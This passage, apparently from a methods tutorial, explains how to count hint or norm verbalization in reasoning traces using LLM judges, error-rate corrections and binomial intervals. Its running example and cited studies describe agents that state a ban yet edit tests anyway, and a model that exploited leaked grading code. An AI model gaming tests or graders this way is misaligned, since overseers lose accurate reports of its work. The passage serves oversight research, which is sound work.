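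Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that chance switches are equally likely to land on any option. On a four-option question, leaving out the model's original answer and the hinted one, two options remain. Let $s_h$ be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and $s_o$ the share on which it switches to either of the other two. Chance switches to the hinted option should then occur at a rate of about $s_o/2$, so the hint caused a fraction

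$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{s_o/2}{s_h}$$

of the switches to it. Dividing the raw acknowledgment rate by $\alpha$ gives the corrected rate. Suppose that out of 100 questions the model switches to the hinted option on 30 and to another option on 10. About 5 of the 30 switches are then due to chance. If 10 traces acknowledge the hint, the raw rate is 10/30, or 33%, and the corrected rate is 10/25, or 40%.

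METR objects that models don't guess evenly among the options. A model that has ruled out two wrong options out of four has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. When METR put 198 difficult science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without a hint, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. That is 31%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among all four options. METR avoided this issue in its own experiments by using mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and keeping only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a hint.

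The size of the problem depends on how likely the model was to give the hinted answer without the hint. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this on three small reasoning models. They ran each question 200 or 500 times without a hint and as many times with a hint that attributed an answer to a professor, a friend or a dog. When the unhinted probability of that answer was between 10% and 90%, a hint from a given source raised its log-odds by a roughly constant amount on average, though the effect varied widely between questions. Raising the log-odds by a constant amount multiplies the odds (the probability of the answer divided by the probability of giving a different one) by a constant factor.

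Suppose that factor is 7. An answer with a 10% probability without the hint rises to 44% with it, so about 10 of every 44 hinted answers would have occurred anyway. An answer that starts at 50% rises to 88%, so about 50 of every 88 would have occurred anyway. A single overall correction is therefore too large for the first kind of question and too small for the second.

The correction is least accurate when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only cause a switch on a question that the model first got wrong, and if the model gets that question right on a second attempt, it switches to the hinted answer even if the hint had no effect. Chance switches are therefore more common to the hinted option than to the others, but the correction assumes they are not. Suppose the model switches to a correct hint on 40 of 100 such questions, would have made 20 of those switches without the hint, and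 moves to another wrong option on 6. The correction removes 3 chance switches when it should remove 20. With 10 acknowledgments, the corrected rate is 10/37, or 27%, but the rate among switches that the hint caused is 10/20, or 50%.

A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' test, in which people designed the experiments and an automated system ran them, shows how much chance switches can affect the results. It covered thirty models and all six kinds of hint, with each question asked once per hint. All thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. To measure how much of this gap came from chance switches, the researchers retested the models without hints on questions they had got wrong, for five attempts in total, and dropped any question a model answered correctly at least once. This removed about 41% of the items and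 reduced the median gap to 19 points, though all thirty models still showed a gap.

Some of the remaining 19 points may have the same cause, because a model that solves a question 15% of the time still has a 44% chance of failing all five attempts. The samples were also small, since most models got only 14 to 63 of the general-knowledge questions wrong on their own.

The coding rule also accounts for part of the gap. The judge applied a dependence rule, which a trace can easily fail when sound reasoning leads to the same correct answer. When the researchers counted any mention of the hint, the median gap was about 21 points instead of 34. The direction of the gap is better supported than its size, because most of the newer models output only a summary of their reasoning and the rates varied with the choice of judge.

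Turpin and colleagues use a different check that needs no unhinted run. They ask the question twice, with hints pointing to two different wrong options, and count the model as influenced only if it follows the hint both times. A model that wasn't influenced would have to match the hint by coincidence twice to be counted.

### At least one statement in k samples

The last rate in the first table grows with the number of samples. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a rate of this kind, which they call faithful@k, to argue that researchers have been too quick to call silent traces unfaithful. For each question, they draw 128 samples with a hint and keep the $n$ samples in which the model switches to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these verbalize the hint, then

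$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ silent traces divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$ traces, so it is the probability that $k$ randomly chosen traces include no verbalization.

For one of the team's 12 flagged prompts, counting all 25 samples, $n = 25$ and $c = 5$. A single trace has a 20% chance of containing the statement. For $k = 10$, the formula gives

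$$1 - \frac{\binom{20}{10}}{\binom{25}{10}} = 1 - \frac{184{,}756}{3{,}268{,}760} \approx 94\%.$$

Putting 20% into $1 - (1 - p)^{10}$ gives 89% instead, which would be right if the true rate were known to be exactly 20%. When the rate is estimated from a few samples, this calculation is too low on average, and the formula with combinations corrects for that.

Averaged over all 40 prompts, the chance of at least one statement is 6% for one sample, 21% for five, 28% for ten and 30% for all 25. The chance can't exceed 30% because 28 of the prompts had no flags. A claim that agents state the ban "on 30% of prompts" therefore means little without the number of samples per prompt.

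Zaman and Srivastava found large differences across models and hints. Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. The curves for all three models were almost flat when the answer was hidden in data tags or marked by black squares. The curve for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, rose with all three hints, and rose most with the professor hint.

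They take the rising curves as a sign that a trace that doesn't mention the norm is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. A trace compresses a large computation into a short text, so it will leave out some of what influenced the answer, and another trace may include what the first left out. They argue that if the model were unfaithful, drawing more samples would not help reveal these influences.

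The curves are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because any rate above zero produces a rising curve. If every sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be about 0.9, and if the chance of mentioning the data tags were 0.1%, it would be under 0.02. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure might simply pick out the occasional faithful run, but argue that this would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. However, a difference in base rates is enough to make one curve steep and another flat, as in this example. Because they varied the number of samples and not the length of the traces, the experiment doesn't directly test their suggestion that tight token limits cause models to leave hints unmentioned.

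Requiring only one success among the samples also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a model never mentioned the hint, a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of its traces would still produce a faithful@16 of 56%. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against their own labels, only 36% of its flags were correct. The flat curves suggest that false alarms were rare for data tags and black squares, but they may have been more common for the professor hint, because a trace can easily mention the professor in passing.

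Their better evidence comes from another experiment, in which they took traces that answered a hinted question without mentioning the hint and attached them to the same question with the hint removed. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models. The hint had therefore shaped the reasoning in those traces, which fits an incomplete account better than a made-up justification.

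For oversight, though, it makes little difference why the ban is missing from a trace. Someone reviewing a deployed agent's work normally has one trace for each action, so the relevant rate is the one at $k = 1$, which is 20% on the team's 12 flagged prompts and 6% overall. Larger values of $k$ matter to an investigator who can rerun the prompt after an incident. On one of those 12 prompts, ten reruns would very probably produce a trace in which the agent states the ban. That would show that the agent can connect the ban with the edit, but not that it did so in the run under investigation.

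## How far an LLM judge can be trusted to do the counting

So far, the team in the running example has treated its judge's 60 flags as the true count. But an LLM judge flags some traces that don't state the ban and misses some that do. Its sensitivity is the share of traces stating the ban that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the remaining traces that it leaves unflagged. If the team knows both, it can estimate from the flagged rate how often agents state the ban.

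### Setting up the judge and checking it by hand

The judge's prompt should state the coding rule and give examples of responses that count and responses that don't. Zaman and Srivastava's prompt describes two kinds that count and four that don't. In one of those four, the model mentions the professor but writes that it would have picked the same answer anyway. The judge must also copy up to three exact passages from the response before giving a verdict.

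If the judge must quote the trace verbatim, a program can reject any flag whose quote isn't there. But this requirement can't recover statements the judge overlooked, and a real quote may not support the verdict. Most of the flags from Zaman and Srivastava's judge were wrong even though it had to provide quotes.

People then label some of the traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. Ideally, two people label each trace independently and then settle their disagreements, because the human labels serve as the ground truth for every later step.

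If researchers read only the traces the judge flagged, they will learn how many flags are false but nothing about the statements the judge missed. A simple random sample avoids this problem but is inefficient, since few traces will contain a rare statement. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged traces separately and weight the results.

Suppose the team reads all 60 flagged traces and a random 340 of the 940 unflagged ones. It finds the statement in 31 of the flagged traces and 2 of the unflagged ones. Each unflagged trace it read represents 940/340, or about 2.8, so the judge missed about 5.5 statements in all. Rounded to whole traces, the estimates are:

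| | States the ban | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 29 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 6 | 934 | 940 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 31/36.5, or 0.85, and specificity is 934.5/963.5, or 0.97. Without the weighting, the team would have estimated sensitivity as 31/33, or 0.94. The weighted figure is uncertain because it depends on only two missed statements, and a third miss would have lowered it to 0.79.

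### Correcting the raw rate

Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $p$ the flagged rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ the sensitivity and specificity. Flags come either from traces that contain the statement or from traces that don't, so

$$p = \theta\, Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. For the team, the correction gives $0.03/0.82$, or 3.7%. The judge flags 31 of the 37 traces that state the ban (85%) and 29 of the 963 that don't (3%). Nearly half of its flags are false, although it labels more than 96% of all traces correctly.

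Specificity matters most for rare statements, because the judge has many more chances to flag a sample wrongly than to miss a real statement. The table shows what a flagged rate of 6% would mean for judges of different quality.

| | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.75 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| Sensitivity 0.85 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.95 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

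A two-point change in specificity affects the result more than a twenty-point change in sensitivity. At a specificity of 0.94, false positives would account for all 60 flags, and the corrected rate would be zero. At lower specificities, the formula gives a negative rate, so the flags provide no evidence that agents ever state the ban. With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

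If the judge makes the same errors on the 200 traces in which the agent edited the tests as on the rest, the correction lowers the share of those 200 in which the agent stated the ban from 7.5% to 5.5%, or 11 traces. After correction, about 30% of the 37 agents that stated the ban edited the tests anyway, compared with 25% in the raw counts. The assumption of equal errors is doubtful if the judge can see what the agent did, because it may then be more likely to count an ambiguous sentence as stating the ban when a violation follows.

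Some studies report precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of specificity. Precision is harder to apply to other studies because it depends on how common the statement is. The team's judge has a precision of 52%, but this would rise to 88% at the same sensitivity and specificity if agents stated the ban in 20% of traces.

### Adding the calibration error to the interval

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the interval around the corrected rate must allow for errors in them. Let $n$ be the number of traces the judge labeled, $m_1$ the number of hand-labeled traces that contain the statement, and $m_0$ the number that don't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

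$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

Suppose the team had read none of its own traces and had taken the judge's error rates from an earlier set of 220 hand-labeled traces. In that set, the judge flagged 17 of the 20 traces that stated the ban and 6 of the 200 that didn't. If the team treated those rates as exact, its 95% interval would be 1.9% to 5.5%. Including their sampling error widens the interval to 0.3% to 7.0%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count to make estimates from small samples more stable, which gives an interval of 0 to 7.2%. All three intervals are calculated as if the 1,000 traces were independent, but samples from the same prompt are not.

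Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about two-thirds of this variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for only 4%. Hand-labeling another 200 traces that don't state the ban would reduce the margin from 3.4 to 2.8 points, while doubling the 20 that do would hardly change it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labeling.

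The team gets a much better estimate by reading its own flagged traces. It then knows which flags are false and only has to estimate how many statements the judge missed. With the 400 labels described earlier, its interval is roughly 2.3% to 5.0%, and most of the improvement comes from reading the 60 flagged traces. The formula is most useful when there are too many flags to read, or when the same judge later labels new traces that nobody will check.

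### When the correction misleads

The correction assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates in the study as in the hand-labeled set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the hand-labeled set can still contain a larger share of true statements than the study without causing bias.

The judge's error rates may well differ between models that a team wants to compare. Suppose two models each state the ban in 3.7% of traces, but the second model's traces are tidier, and the judge's specificity is 0.99 on them and 0.97 on the first model's. The judge flags 6% of the first model's traces and 4.1% of the second's. If the team corrects both figures using the specificity it measured on the first model, it gets 3.7% and 1.3%, and wrongly reports that the first model states the ban almost three times as often. The uncorrected rates would have been less misleading.

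*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem using Youden's J, a measure of judge quality equal to $Se + Sp - 1$. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Because the correction divides by J, a weak judge magnifies any mismatch in calibration. In one test, LLM judges marked exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One of the judges had a J of 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's on mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology. On biology, a comparison that used one calibration set for both models favored the wrong model with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

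Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set between them. If the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, sharing is not justified. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because the sample can be too small to detect a real difference.

An alternative method, PPI++, starts with the rate people found in a hand-labeled sample. It then adjusts this rate by a multiple of the difference between the judge's flagged rates on the study traces and on the hand-labeled ones. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals remained accurate even with weak judges. But it needs hand labels for every model, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues find that such methods become biased when the hand-labeled traces don't represent the rest. PPI++ is therefore better suited to a team that can label a random sample of its own traces than to one that borrows labels from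 elsewhere.

Error rates can also vary between prompts, as they must in the running example. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of traces on every prompt, the 700 traces from the 28 prompts without flags would have produced about 20 false flags. They produced none, so all 29 false flags are on the other 12 prompts. Perhaps agents copy out their instructions more often on those tasks, and the judge wrongly flags the copied text as recognition of a breach.

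The overall 3.7% still holds because 0.97 is the average specificity across all 40 prompts. But applying the formula to a single flagged prompt would turn its raw rate of 20% into 21%, while the average true rate on those 12 prompts, estimated from the hand labels, is only 10% to 12%. To correct prompt-level rates, the team needs error rates for that kind of prompt.

### How accurate judges have been

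Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with their own labels on 100 traces and found 80% agreement. But their figures imply that only 16 of the traces verbalized the hint, so a judge that never flagged anything would have reached 84%. They also tested GPT-4o on the same traces. The counts below are reconstructed from the percentages they report.

| Judge | Agreement | True statements flagged | False flags | Raw rate (true rate 16%) |
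|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 5 of 16 | 9 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 4 of 16 | 1 | 5% |

A judge can agree well with human labels and still give a poor estimate of the rate. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more often than gpt-oss-20b did, but its raw rate was much further from the true rate. The raw rate from gpt-oss-20b was close only because its 9 false flags nearly offset the 11 statements it missed.

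In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) report a higher figure, with their judge agreeing with human annotations 93% of the time. But they had asked the models outright whether each prompt was a test, and the judge only sorted the reasons the models gave, such as the format of the question or a memory of the benchmark. That is easier than finding an unprompted remark in a long trace, so the 93% doesn't apply to counts of spontaneous awareness or of norm recognition.

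An LLM judge's errors can reverse a trend. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes the way a model reconsiders its own steps. A panel of annotators and two LLM judges labeled the same 60 sentences from traces written before and after training. The table shows the share labeled as revisions, weighted by how common each type of sentence was.

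| Labels from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Main judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Other judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The main judge's kappa with the panel was 0.64, which many researchers would accept, and the other judge's was only slightly higher, at 0.71. Yet the main judge's labels showed revisions becoming half as common after training, when the panel found a twelvefold rise. Nearly all of the main judge's flags in traces from before training were false, so its specificity on those must have been 0.75 or lower, while on later traces it must have been at least 0.85. A calibration set from either stage would therefore have given the wrong correction for the other. Sixty sentences are too few to measure these rates precisely, but the example is close to the team's problem, which also involves a rare kind of statement in traces from two versions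 of a model.

Newer and older judges can also disagree. In the 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' hint test, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same DeepSeek R1 traces under the same prompt. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments, and its rate was close to the 39% that Chen and colleagues published. This suggests that the choice of judge explains part of the gap between their result and later ones. The replication had no human labels, so it couldn't show which judge was more accurate overall.

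In one disputed trace, the older judge, Claude 3 Opus, seems to have made an error. DeepSeek R1 worked out that C was the right answer to a medical ethics question, then noticed leaked grading code that accepted only B. It wrote that it shouldn't rely on the code, but later chose B because of it. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as an acknowledgment. Claude 3 Opus did not, reasoning that R1 had argued against using the code and mistakenly stating that R1 had answered C. A norm study will have many traces in which an agent states a reason not to do something and then does it, so the team should include some in its hand-labeled set.

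### Whether the judge repeats itself

Judges are language models too, so a judge may label the same trace differently on different runs. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this on aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On items near the pass/fail line, the verdicts differed in up to about half of 20 runs.

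Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even under forced greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges changed their votes at temperature 0, and attributed this partly to randomness in the software that runs the model. Such small variations matter only when two verdicts are almost equally probable. Users can no longer set the temperature for some newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

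An LLM judge can be consistent without being accurate. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models decide which of two answers was better by scoring each answer separately, and repeated every judgment ten times. At a temperature of 0.01, Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict on successive runs 98% of the time but agreed with the human verdict only 51% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, its consistency fell to 87%, but its agreement with people barely changed, at 50%. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made it less consistent at both temperatures.

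Random flips have little effect on an average over many traces. If the team's judge were undecided on 20 of the 1,000 traces and flagged each with a probability of one-half, the number of flags would typically vary by about two between runs, which changes the overall rate by 0.2 percentage points. But on a single prompt with 25 samples, two flags change the rate by 8 points. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows the same pattern with graded scores. When a judge scored 30 responses five times each, the typical spread of its scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.0, but its average scores tracked the intended level of sycophancy equally well.

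The team can run its judge three or five times on each trace, take the majority label, and have a person read the traces with split votes. It should then measure sensitivity and specificity for this whole procedure, because a majority vote may have different error rates from a single run. Repeated runs won't correct a consistent bias, such as always mistaking copied instructions for recognition.

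### What the judge gets to read

Long traces are expensive to judge, so some researchers shorten them. In Young's hint test, a model could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 65,000 characters of English. The three LLM judges that read traces that had no keyword match were given at most 4,000 characters of each. The Claude Sonnet 4 judge was given at most 8,000, with the middle removed from longer traces. Young did not measure how these cuts affected the rates.

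Under a mention rule, a cut can only remove evidence, so it lowers sensitivity and makes the rate too low. Under a dependence rule, a cut can make the rate too low or too high. If it removes the sentence in which the model defers to the professor, the judge will miss a true case. If it removes the model's independent working, the judge may mistake a passing mention for the reason for the answer.

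The breach rule in a norm study is especially vulnerable to truncation of the trace. A judge given only the beginning may get the instructions the agent copied out but not the agent's later statement that an edit would break them. Cutting the middle keeps the end of the trace, but in a long run it can still remove the part where the agent decides what to do.

The only direct measurement here shows that truncating traces has a small effect. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a study of how to test models cheaply on money-laundering cases, applied keyword checks to 1,000 records. 538 records passed when the checks covered the full traces, and 531 passed when they covered only the first 8,000 characters. This is weak evidence about agents, whose traces may be much longer and whose admissions may come late.

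Missing traces mattered more in that study. Of the 1,000 records, 148 had no trace, and the checks counted them as failures. Excluding them raises the pass rate from 54% to 63%. A norm study should record an empty trace as missing data, not as the agent failing to state the norm.

Hand labels can correct for showing the judge a shortened trace, but only if the labelers read the full trace. Suppose a tenth of the statements the team's judge would have flagged are in the missing text. Its sensitivity falls from 0.85 to about 0.77, and labelers who read the full trace will detect the drop. If they read only the shortened trace, they will miss those statements too and still estimate sensitivity at about 0.85.

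For many closed models, including the GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models in the replication of Chen and colleagues' test, outsiders can read only a summary of the trace. A summary can leave out a brief remark about a rule, which lowers the measured rate, or turn a vague remark into a clear one, which raises it. Outsiders can check how well the judge reads the summaries but not how many statements the summaries omit or add. If the summaries kept only 60% of the statements of the ban, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 would find 51% of the original statements, but the correction would still use 0.85.

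A rate computed from summaries therefore measures how often norm recognition appears in the summaries. Comparing it with a rate from full traces can make one model seem to verbalize norm recognition more often than another when the only difference is in what their developers release. Comparing two models using summaries of both also assumes that the summaries preserve such statements equally well, which only the developers can check.

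## How many samples one prompt needs

To isolate the error due to chance, suppose for now that the judge is perfect and that all 60 of its flags are correct. The team's counts would still vary. If an agent states the ban with a probability of 20% on some prompt, it will do so in 2 to 8 of 25 samples about 93% of the time, so the team could easily report a rate of 8% or 32%.

Treat each sample as a yes or a no, where yes has the same probability $p$ every time and no sample affects another. The number $k$ of statements in $n$ samples then follows the binomial distribution:

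$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

These assumptions are reasonable for separate runs of one prompt on one version of a model under the same settings. They fail if the software returns cached responses or if the developer updates the model partway through. They also fail under greedy decoding, which produces nearly identical traces, so 25 traces are hardly more informative than one.

### Intervals for a single prompt

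A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that one particular interval, such as 9% to 39%, contains the true rate. The share of experiments in which the interval actually contains the true rate is called its coverage, which can fall well below 95% if the procedure relies on a poor approximation.

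The most common procedure takes the observed rate $\hat p = k/n$ and goes about two standard errors either way:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for model evaluations with many questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. If 0 of 25 traces state the ban, the expression under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 25 traces were enough to prove that the agent never states it. If 1 of 25 does, the interval starts at −3.7%, which is impossible.

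The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates it from each candidate for the true rate instead, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With 0 of 25, a candidate of 10% has a standard error of 6 points. The observed 0% is 1.7 standard errors away, so 10% stays in. A candidate of 15% has a standard error of 7.1 points, which puts 0% about 2.1 standard errors away, so 15% drops out. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

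$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. It excludes any rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or more statements, or $k$ or fewer, is under 2.5%. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

| Statements | Two standard errors | Wilson | Exact |
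|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13.3% | 0% to 13.7% |
| 1 of 25 | −3.7% to 11.7% | 0.7% to 19.5% | 0.1% to 20.4% |
| 5 of 25 | 4.3% to 35.7% | 8.9% to 39.1% | 6.8% to 40.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |

The agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39% on each of the 12 flagged prompts, and as high as about 13% on each of the 28 prompts without flags. An agent that states a ban in all ten sampled traces may still omit it more than a quarter of the time.

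When none of a prompt's $n$ samples contains a statement, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on $p$ of $3/n$. The chance of seeing no statements is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 25 samples the rule gives 12%, slightly below the limits in the table, because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end, while the two-sided intervals allow 2.5%.

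Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no events were detected. *REIN* (2026), which concerns training models to abstain when they are unreliable, applies the same reasoning to questions that a model has never answered correctly. The upper limit on the model's chance of answering such a question correctly is still 31% after 8 failures, 17% after 16, 9% after 32 and 4.6% after 64.

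### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these procedures on simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates at random from between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results). With 100 results, the two-standard-error interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and it did worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely. They have zero width at 0 of 25 too, since every resample contains only noes. The Wilson interval's coverage was close to 95% even on small datasets, while the exact interval was too wide.

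The 92.5% is an average over rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it understates the problem for rare statements. If the true rate is 2% and the team draws 25 samples, no trace contains the statement in 60% of experiments. In those experiments the two-standard-error interval misses the true rate, so its coverage is about 40%. The Wilson interval covers the true rate 91% of the time and the exact interval 99%.

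A larger sample doesn't always make the usual confidence interval formula more accurate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the formula's coverage, or how often its interval contains the true rate, for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 samples, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of experiments produce exactly one yes, and the interval calculated from one yes just includes 0.5% at 591 samples but just misses it at 592.

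For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one, and call the exact interval "wastefully conservative". But they find that the Wilson interval's coverage dips to about 84% when the true rate is near $0.18/n$, which is 0.7% for 25 samples. The Wilson interval is a good default for describing a prompt's rate, but there is more reason to accept the exact interval's extra width when certifying that a rate is below some limit.

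Bowyer and colleagues favor a Bayesian interval, which performed about as well as Wilson in their simulations and is easier to extend to more complicated designs. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believes about $p$ before seeing data. Their prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ statements in $n$ samples, the updated distribution is

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1),$$

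and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 5 of 25 it is 9% to 39%, the same as Wilson to the nearest point. Unlike a confidence interval, it does mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside, provided one accepts the prior.

That prior is questionable for rare statements. For 0 of 25, the interval is 0.1% to 13.2%, which excludes zero only because each end leaves out 2.5% of the distribution. The prior also pulls estimates toward 50%. The mean of the updated distribution is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, or 3.7% for a prompt with no statements. Averaging these means over the team's 40 prompts would give 9.3%, although only 6% of the traces contain a statement of the ban. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated rates that didn't match their prior, the intervals were too wide on small datasets, but the problem shrank quickly as the data grew.

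### Finding a statement and measuring its rate

A researcher may want to know whether an agent ever states the ban on a given prompt, or how often it does. These aims need very different numbers of samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one statement, the researcher needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

samples. To estimate the rate to within a margin $m$, the number is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

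This second formula comes from the two-standard-error interval, which is accurate enough for planning. Both formulas need a guess at $p$, which could come from a small pilot run.

| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one statement | Samples to estimate the rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 385 | ±5 points |
| 10% | 29 | 139 | ±5 points |
| 5% | 59 | 292 | ±2.5 points |
| 1% | 299 | 1,522 | ±0.5 points |

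The margin of error gets smaller further down the table because an estimate of "1%, give or take 5 points" would be useless. In the last three rows, the margin is half the true rate.

With 25 samples, the team has a 93% chance of seeing at least one statement on a prompt with a true rate of 10%, but only 72% at a rate of 5% and 22% at 1%. Its 28 prompts with no observed statements may well include some on which the agent occasionally states the ban. Finding a statement still leaves the rate uncertain. If exactly one of 29 traces contains it, the Wilson interval for the rate runs from 0.6% to 17%.

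For rare statements, precision depends almost entirely on how many statements turn up. With $k$ statements, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate, so a margin of two standard errors is roughly half the rate with 15 statements and 9% of it with 500. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of sampling rare model behaviors, drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts so that a behavior with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still appear about 500 times. This was feasible because it used a very small model, limited each response to 50 tokens, and detected the behaviors by automated text matching. Reasoning traces are much longer, and detecting norm verbalization requires a judge, whose false flags would far outnumber the real statements at a rate that low.

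Comparing two versions of a prompt takes even more samples. Suppose the team rewords one task and the count falls from 5 of 25 to 1 of 25. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of −3 to 35 percentage points for the drop, so the rewording may have had no effect. The team would need about 200 samples of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%.

### Why three to ten samples can be enough for refusals

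These numbers seem to conflict with published advice that a few samples per prompt are enough. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open-weight models, 20 times per request, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then checked how often a smaller number of samples gave the same majority label as all 20.

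A single sample matched the 20-sample majority 92.5% of the time, so testing each request once would mislabel about 7.5% of them. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three samples, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment, though fewer are enough at low temperatures. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller sample is part of the 20 it is compared with, and at ten samples it makes up half of them.

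Requests also varied widely around the average. The majority label accounted for an average of 99% of responses to requests about self-harm but only 57% for requests about copyrighted material, where a single sample would be wrong almost as often as right. Norms with unclear boundaries may likewise need more samples than plain prohibitions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

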